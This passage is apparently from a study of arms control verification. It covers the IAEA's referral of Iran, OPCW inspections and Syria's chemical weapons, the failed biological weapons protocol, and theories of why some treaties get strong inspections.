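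The agency's statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that the board delayed this report for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. A managerialist would recommend such a delay, but that approach depends on trust, and the war had removed much of it. The referral has little force because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any new measure. The reversed veto applied only to the old resolutions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

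Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the attacks for what the board complained of. This fairly explains why inspections stopped in June 2025, but not the board's original finding, which came the day before the bombing and concerned older uranium traces. Iran's ambassador to the agency also said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments replied that the agency itself had said no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out. Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

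Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had visited only one site that quarter, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr, in September (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, inspectors had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, though the goal is to check it every month. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared uranium out of weapons, but that does not mean it concluded that Iran had diverted any.

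Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a November report in which Grossi encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical measures that would let inspectors return. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, though he did not condemn Israel by name. Iran may also refuse because an exact record of where its uranium is could help the United States and Israel choose their next targets.

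## Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The IAEA can estimate how much uranium a bomb needs and look for that amount. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no such figure, because factories use some ingredients of chemical weapons by the thousand tonnes to make plastics, pesticides and ink. Its inspectors still visit private companies in dozens of countries to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost as many members but no inspectors.

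The chemical treaty defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research into protection against chemical weapons, and holds an amount that fits that use. For example, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

### Stockpiles and factories

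A member that has chemical weapons must declare them, let inspectors check its stockpile against the declaration, and destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. Inspectors were present whenever the destruction plants were running. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

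The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012. Destroying the chemicals safely cost far more than either had expected, and Americans fought the incinerators planned near their homes. In December 2011 the treaty's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the two countries keep destroying their weapons after the deadline under closer reporting. This was the managed compliance that Chayes and Chayes describe, and it worked because both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons.

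The treaty regulates industry through three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a lethal weapon in the First World War that is now used to make plastics.

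A company must declare any plant that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is one tonne for declaration and ten tonnes for inspection. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. Inspectors can also visit many plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

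Inspectors give a Schedule 2 plant 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last four days, and other commercial plants five days' notice of a one-day visit. They tour the equipment, compare the records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take samples, they can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which keeps the company's other products secret. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 industry visits a year among several thousand plants, so they visited most plants only rarely.

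The lists can also fall behind new developments in chemistry. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the Soviet Union had developed. The attack was illegal because of its purpose, but the members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019.

Inspectors deal with governments and declared plants, so the treaty leaves individuals to national law. It requires member countries to make the banned activities crimes. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, calls this the most important of the treaty's national requirements. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, which Revill and colleagues consider a potent economic incentive.

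### How a challenge inspection would work

Routine visits cover only declared plants. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The accused country may not refuse, although it could refuse a challenge inspection under the CFE treaty.

The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's director general and its 41-member Executive Council, stating which rule it thinks the other country has broken and why. It must name the site early enough to give the host at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors land. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead by default, as with snapback in the Iran deal.

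After the team lands, the host has 24 hours to accept the accuser's boundary around the site or propose another that encloses it. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. If they cannot agree on the line within another 72 hours, the host's version stands. The treaty requires the host to start recording all outgoing vehicles within 12 hours of the landing, to discourage it from using this time to empty the site. At the boundary, the inspectors can film the exits, check vehicles and take air and soil samples.

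The host can keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, after they land. They then have up to 84 hours inside, under managed access, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. The team reports what it found, and the council decides whether the host broke the treaty. If the council decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it can make the accuser pay some of the cost.

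No member has requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of violating the treaty. One deterrent is that the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials, with American advisers, searched the ship in port and found none, and China still cites the episode. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it can expect a request to inspect one of its own military sites in return.

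The United States has made such a return visit easier to block. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty permits no such refusal. The law also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Other governments can hardly expect a rival to accept an inspection that the United States reserves the right to refuse.

Governments also have less confrontational options. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison used there rather than request an inspection in Russia, where inspectors would have needed to know which building to search. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but this becomes less plausible each year that nobody requests one.

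### Syria joins the treaty

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's government, which denied responsibility. Syria avoided the strikes by agreeing, under American and Russian pressure, to join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

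The arrangement combined a threat with extensive practical help. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried them out of the country during the civil war, and the last shipment left in June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). An air campaign could hardly have disposed of this much material as safely.

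But these figures covered only what Syria had declared. From 2014 a special OPCW team questioned officials and took samples to find out what was missing. It raised 26 problems with the declaration and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria kept answering questions, amending its declaration and holding meetings, so it appeared to be taking part in the managerial process. The OPCW's director general later called this "11 years of obstruction" (OPCW, *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2025).

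### Naming the attackers

The attacks continued. Many used chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules and which Syria could lawfully keep for treating water. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a year later chlorine killed dozens more in Douma. The United States responded to both attacks with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

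The OPCW's first investigators could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to say who. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia rejected the findings against its ally and in November 2017 vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

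Western governments then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify attackers in Syria. Russia argued that this exceeded the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers. Supporters answered that the ban would mean little if investigators could not name violators. Both sides had a point, since the treaty does not explicitly mention this power but does require members to ensure compliance, and by then the Security Council could not act.

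In April 2020 the new team found that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where it had made and stored those weapons, declare any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation. According to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), no member had received this penalty before.

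The suspension took away only a vote in The Hague. In the terms of the enforcement model, that loss was far smaller than the benefit Assad's government thought it gained from chemical weapons in a war for its survival. A heavier collective penalty would have needed Security Council approval, which Russia could veto. The American air strikes hurt Assad more, but they were occasional and did not open the hidden sites to inspectors.

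### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed sites where it believed chemical weapons remained, to keep them out of the rebels' hands. The new government inherited Syria's obligations under the treaty and invited inspectors back. They began work in March 2025.

Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information suggesting that over 100 others might have played some part in the programme. If all of them did, the government had declared only about one site in five. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites, found two chemical warfare agents in rotting barrels underground, and received dozens of boxes of documents. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared before anyone could establish what they contained.

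That month the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. In June Syria added to its declaration another production facility, empty munitions and an ingredient of nerve agents. Syrian authorities had arrested 18 people over the programme, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Prosecutions complicate the clean-up because inspectors must preserve evidence from weapons that may be leaking and too dangerous to move.

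Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after meeting every demand. The members loosened that condition in November 2025 by letting the Executive Council take account of progress. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not yet fully met any of the demands, but the council restored its rights in July. The proposal had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Loosening the condition was sensible, because holding a cooperative government to the old terms would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy.

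In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 empty aerial bombs. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that this was the first destruction of Syrian chemical weapons inspectors had verified since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She added that a team had just identified what seemed to be more equipment from the programme. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that he does not believe the declaration will ever be completely accurate.

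At a Security Council meeting in September, Russia's representative blamed the long delay on the inspectors, accusing them of dragging out the work for political reasons (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The undeclared bombs make that hard to accept, because the inspectors had been asking for years about weapons that Syria turned out to have.

Consultation and technical help removed most of Assad's chemical arsenal once he decided to give it up, but could not make him reveal the part he wanted to keep. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, the main change came when new leaders took over, though the inspectors' unanswered questions gave the new Syrian government a list of things to look for.

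### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate. Treaties since the Second World War have commonly included compliance mechanisms, and Dunworth notes that the convention is an important exception. Its negotiators accepted the lack of inspections in 1972 partly because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought them of little military use. A member can ask another for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

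The Soviet Union was one of those permanent members, and it enlarged its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the ban. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s. Including its military laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. After the Soviet Union fell, he and his colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

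Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four institutes, where they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs. They left convinced that the work was for weapons, though their hosts said it was for vaccines and defence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits, but the visits stopped within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

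### The failed protocol

These discoveries strengthened the case for inspections, and in 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to provide for them. By spring 2001 the chairman had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of the declared facilities at random to check the declarations, and it could have investigated suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the text and said redrafting could not fix it.

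The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. Accounting for material, which works for uranium, is of little use in biology because living things multiply. A culture that doubles every half-hour grows about a thousandfold in five hours. A country therefore needs no large stockpile, and it can sterilise its equipment and go back to making vaccines. American officials feared that a clean report would give false assurance. Supporters replied that visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. UNSCOM had helped to expose Iraq's biological programme by tracing imports of growth medium, so detection was possible, but it had powers no country would accept voluntarily.

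The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs, to study the threat. The government said the projects were defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors would have had trouble telling them from the early stages of a weapons programme, much as visitors to Biopreparat had to judge Soviet claims about vaccines. But this difficulty is also a reason for openness, because secret defensive work can frighten other countries into starting programmes of their own.

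The dispute over export controls had less to do with inspections. The United States and its allies restrict sales of germs and laboratory equipment to countries they distrust. Iran and others argued that members of a verified treaty should be able to trade freely, and the United States feared that the protocol would weaken the controls. Other governments also had doubts about the text, but because the United States rejected it, they never had to reveal whether they would have signed.

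### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The remaining American objection was commercial secrecy, which had once worried chemical companies too. The companies became involved early in the negotiations on the chemical treaty, and their representatives publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Governments ran practice inspections at working plants, which let companies see what an inspector might learn and suggest ways to keep it confidential. Negotiators adopted rules on confidential information and set thresholds that exempted most small users.

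The companies also had reasons to want the treaty. Western suppliers had embarrassed the industry by selling Iraq ingredients for its chemical weapons. Companies were already accustomed to government inspectors checking their plants for safety and pollution. In 1997, when the US Senate was deciding whether to ratify, the industry's main American trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

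Drug companies had more to lose from inspections than chemical companies did, and less to gain. A bulk chemical is often an old product that many firms know how to make, while a biotechnology company may depend on one strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows. A single sample could contain the strain, and a visitor might learn something valuable just from the layout of the equipment. Companies also worried that the public would associate an inspected vaccine plant with germ warfare. Russian officials had toured American drug-company sites in 1994 as part of the two countries' exchange of visits, and the experience did not make the industry more willing to accept inspections.

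The American drug industry was willing to consider investigations of serious suspicions, with strict managed access, but opposed random visits. Practice visits in Britain and elsewhere suggested that companies could protect their secrets, though few American firms tested this. The protocol also offered drug companies no benefit comparable to the chemical companies' protected exports. In 1997, senators had heard from a chemical industry that wanted inspectors. The drug companies' opposition was probably not decisive by itself, because the American government had its own objections, but it gave the government another reason to reject the protocol in 2001.

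### The working group in 2026

For two decades after the protocol failed, the members mostly discussed less contentious matters such as laboratory safety and national laws. Members also exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports, and many members do not send them. In December 2022 the members created a working group to develop measures, some possibly legally binding, on seven subjects, including compliance and verification.

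The group decides by consensus. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on a package built around two advisory bodies, one for science and one for international cooperation, which would have been far less intrusive than inspections. The members had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, and it is supposed to report before their next review conference, due by 2027. In November 2026 the convention had 189 members and still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

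In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats involving AI and attacks on agriculture and equipment. Broader coverage would make an agreement more useful but give each of the 189 members more to object to.

The United States has become more open to verification, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software might help analysts spot unusual purchases or research, but it would need laboratory information that members have no duty to provide, and someone would still have to visit suspicious laboratories.

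## Why some treaties get strong verification and others do not

The ABM Treaty, like the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors. The United States could look for large Soviet radars from space, but satellites cannot show what is growing in a fermenter. The table shows how the main agreements worked and where they stood in late 2026.

| Agreement | What it limits | Who inspects | What triggers a visit | Who judges | After a suspected breach | Outcome |
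|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | Nobody; satellites watch | No visits | Each government | Six years of talks, then the Soviet radar came down | US withdrew, 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | The other party | Yearly quota at listed sites, until 2001 | Each government | Accusations, no agreed facts | Ended 2019 |
| START I, New START | Long-range missiles, bombers, warheads | The other party | Yearly quota | Each government | Red box for the RS-24; later, mutual suspension | Expired 2009 and 2026 |
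| CFE | Tanks, artillery, aircraft | Other parties | Quota; refusable challenge inspections | Each government | Extra time, looser limits, then suspension | Russia left, 2023 |
| NPT safeguards | Diversion of nuclear material | IAEA | Routine schedule; special request | IAEA board, Security Council | Referral, sometimes sanctions | In force; North Korea left, 2003 |
| Iran deal | Enrichment, uranium stocks | IAEA | Constant at key plants; request elsewhere | Joint commission | Snapback of UN sanctions | Collapsed |
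| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | OPCW | Routine visits; challenge, never used | Executive Council, members | Syria lost its vote, 2021–2026 | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Nobody | No visits | Security Council, on complaint | A few visits to Soviet sites, then none | In force |

How dangerous a weapon is does not determine how closely foreign inspectors may examine it. Governments have let them into tank regiments and commercial chemical plants, but Russia kept them out of its military biological laboratories.

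### Transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. This helps explain why rivals seldom agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, though in principle they could, and both would save money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

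Their model has a host, which might arm, and a monitor, which could respond by attacking or by arming too. In each period the host can secretly try to build new weapons, with a chance λ of success. If the attempt fails, the monitor has a chance τ of detecting it. The monitor rewards the host for keeping the deal and stops if it learns of cheating. The host has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

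Here δ is the discount factor, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict, G is how much better the host would do with the new weapons than in a conflict without them, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the host risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

As an invented example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 20. A conflict would leave the monitor with 11 and the host with 5, and waste the other 4. New weapons would be worth 15 to the host, so G is 10. Let δ be 0.95 and k be 0.2. The monitor must then be able to detect at least 11 per cent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 31 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

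Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Where satellites and spies can meet it, as with the ABM Treaty's radars, the parties need no inspectors. Otherwise the host has to admit inspectors, and the deal must also meet a security requirement, because what the inspectors see may improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict. In the example with the 10 per cent chance, no deal can survive once those prospects rise from 11 to more than about 14, because the two sides could then expect more in total from breaking the deal than from keeping it. The host foresees this and refuses the inspectors.

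In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, however tempting the weapons. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would get only what it could have had without a deal, and the monitor would lose nothing by trying one. Downs and his colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that some treaties are too ambitious for any punishment to support. Even in the model, the monitor must respond to cheating it detects, and Fred Iklé doubted that governments would.

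How much an inspection reveals depends on what it has to cover and how open the host country is. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors learn less new information in a country with a free press and privately owned factories than in one where the army runs the plants and the government hides the state of its economy.

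A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, as noted earlier, but under the model it needs a better chance of finding hidden warheads than a ceiling does. A few hidden warheads matter most against a rival that has none, as Jerome Wiesner's reasoning about stockpiles implied.

### Battleships, palaces and missile plants

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. Aircraft factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. The Allies knew inspection could work because they had used it to supervise Germany's disarmament after 1919.

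Britain would not accept inspectors itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. If France saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines. The American fear fits the model exactly, but the British one fits it loosely because Britain worried more about losing France's confidence than about helping an enemy attack.

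The naval treaties also show that the theory can explain why governments sign a treaty, but not whether they can catch later cheating. The governments signed because they believed they could monitor the limits well enough. But spies could only count battleships, not determine their weight, and Robert Kaufman found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, according to research by Gregory Koblentz cited by Coe and Vaynman. The office hid Iraq's weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.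 American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

This explanation is better supported than the Iraq Survey Group's view that Saddam was bluffing Iran, for which Koblentz found no evidence. It probably does not explain everything, because Iraq was also hiding its biological programme until 1995, and American statements about sanctions gave it little reason to cooperate.

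In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors would be able to study American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile plant, which led to the inspection post at Votkinsk. It also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a legal one.

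Soviet leaders changed their minds for a different reason. They concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. The plants held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, so the change came partly from how the leaders judged the risk. This makes the theory harder to test, because a government that wants a treaty may also persuade itself that inspections are safe. To address this, Coe and Vaynman use memoirs and Politburo records to show what leaders thought before the deal.

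They calculate that the arms races in these three periods account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much money a solution might have saved, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Domestic politics is the main rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics blocks treaties mostly because the trade-off prevents either side from offering enough access to satisfy the other's hawks. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley describes it, gives hawks a larger role. Some did not want a treaty at all, so more access would not have satisfied them. For example, a nuclear test in a large underground cavity does send out a weaker seismic signal, but opponents of a complete test ban could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheater and insist that any chance of evasion ruled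 out a treaty.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the trade-off between monitoring a treaty and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it. If military uses are hard to distinguish, the parties need closer monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more each inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

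The study covered 24 technologies and counted five of them twice because they changed enough over time, making 29 cases. The prospects for a treaty should be best where military uses are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology has few uses. Only two cases met both conditions: long-range rockets after 1970 and early satellites. In sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft, military uses were easy to distinguish but the technology was widely used. Governments that limited these technologies relied on their own intelligence or kept inspections narrow.

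Another six, including nuclear technology, were hard to distinguish but had few uses, at least in the armed forces. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the NPT needed inspectors. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and from the armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about either. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces.

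The last five cases were widely used, and their military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

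The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no working verification. That is fair if the theory is about verified treaties, but it means that a missing treaty and an unverified one both count as support. The contrast with chemical weapons also depends on a classification that could have gone either way. Vaynman and Volpe describe both kinds of weapon as handled by specialised military units, and both industries as widespread, yet they class chemical technology as having few military uses and modern biotechnology as highly integrated.

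A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Two studies co-written by Jane Vaynman explain the later success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes that set missiles apart from space rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. By 1971 missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in strategic forces by then, which gave both sides more reason to want limits. All three changes came at about the same time, so this comparison cannot show which mattered most.

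### Who does the monitoring

These theories explain how much access governments will allow, but not why some treaties have an international inspectorate and others leave the parties to watch each other. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) compares multilateral agreements on security, trade, money, human rights and the environment. Dai asks whether governments want to protect the people or countries that a violation hurts, and whether those victims can easily tell that they have been harmed and who did it.

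Trade agreements need few inspectors because a company that loses sales to an illegal import barrier notices quickly and knows which country is responsible, and its government will often take up the complaint. Victims of human rights abuses also know what happened, but their own government is usually the violator, so campaign groups have to collect the evidence. Governments' reports on themselves are a poor substitute. In 1992, most parties to the main human rights treaties had several overdue reports.

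A secret nuclear weapon threatens other governments, but they may not notice it until someone tests it. Dai argues that they therefore have reason to pay for a central monitor, especially if a few rich countries care enough to bear most of the cost. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University.

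Her two questions also help explain why the OPCW needed two kinds of investigation in Syria. Outsiders could not see the hidden stockpile, while the victims of a gas attack knew at once that something had happened but often could not prove who had done it.

By Dai's reasoning, the Biological Weapons Convention ought to have a central monitor, since a secret germ programme threatens other governments and gives no warning. But Dai considers the cost of monitoring, not the risk that inspectors might steal or reveal secrets. That risk could make the convention's members unwilling to let a monitor in, even if they need one.

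In theory, a central monitor could remove the trade-off between transparency and security by seeing everything and telling the other parties only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the monitor to report cheating and to keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq made such trust harder. They explain the design of the Iran deal similarly. Iran allowed intensive monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have helped the United States choose targets.

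### Scores for 31 agreements

Miars, Riley and colleagues used a two-day online research sprint, held by the Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, to study whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 of the 128 agreements in the Centre's database from 0 to 100.

The score combines six variables with hand-chosen weights. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means have lower weights. Users can adjust the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes.

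Miars and colleagues score START I highest, at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the Iran deal (48.82). Open Skies scores 36.47, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82, the Antarctic Treaty 17.35 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed 13.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but Miars and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the weapons by risk. Reporting scores to two decimal places also suggests more precision than judgments made over a weekend can provide.

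Miars and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had a reason to demand inspections and enough power to get them, while treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous. *Who Watches?*, by another team from the sprint (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), similarly found that the best predictor of the type of inspection was whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral. The low weight on independence gives less credit to treaties that rely on international inspectors, so someone who valued independence more might rank the agreements differently.

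The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not whether its parties complied. New START scores 56.84 even though no inspections took place under it after March 2020. All four of the highest-scoring agreements have ended, though START I expired on schedule. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty are still in force.

### Does verification produce compliance?

Governments may accept inspectors and comply with a treaty's limits for the same reason, which is that they want the treaty to last. This is close to the selection argument of Downs and his colleagues, and it would make strong verification more a sign of good relations than a cause of compliance. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control as part of a wider effort to prevent war and protect their joint dominance. Weisiger (2024) thinks, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control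 Negotiations*, that anyone designing an enforceable agreement should first ask what would bring the adversaries to negotiate.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with that view unless the Soviet Union had already stopped wanting to upset that order by 1987.

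Simple comparisons can also mislead in the other direction, because governments demand the closest inspections where they most expect cheating. Iraq faced some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted and was among the least cooperative hosts, but the inspections alone did not cause its resistance.

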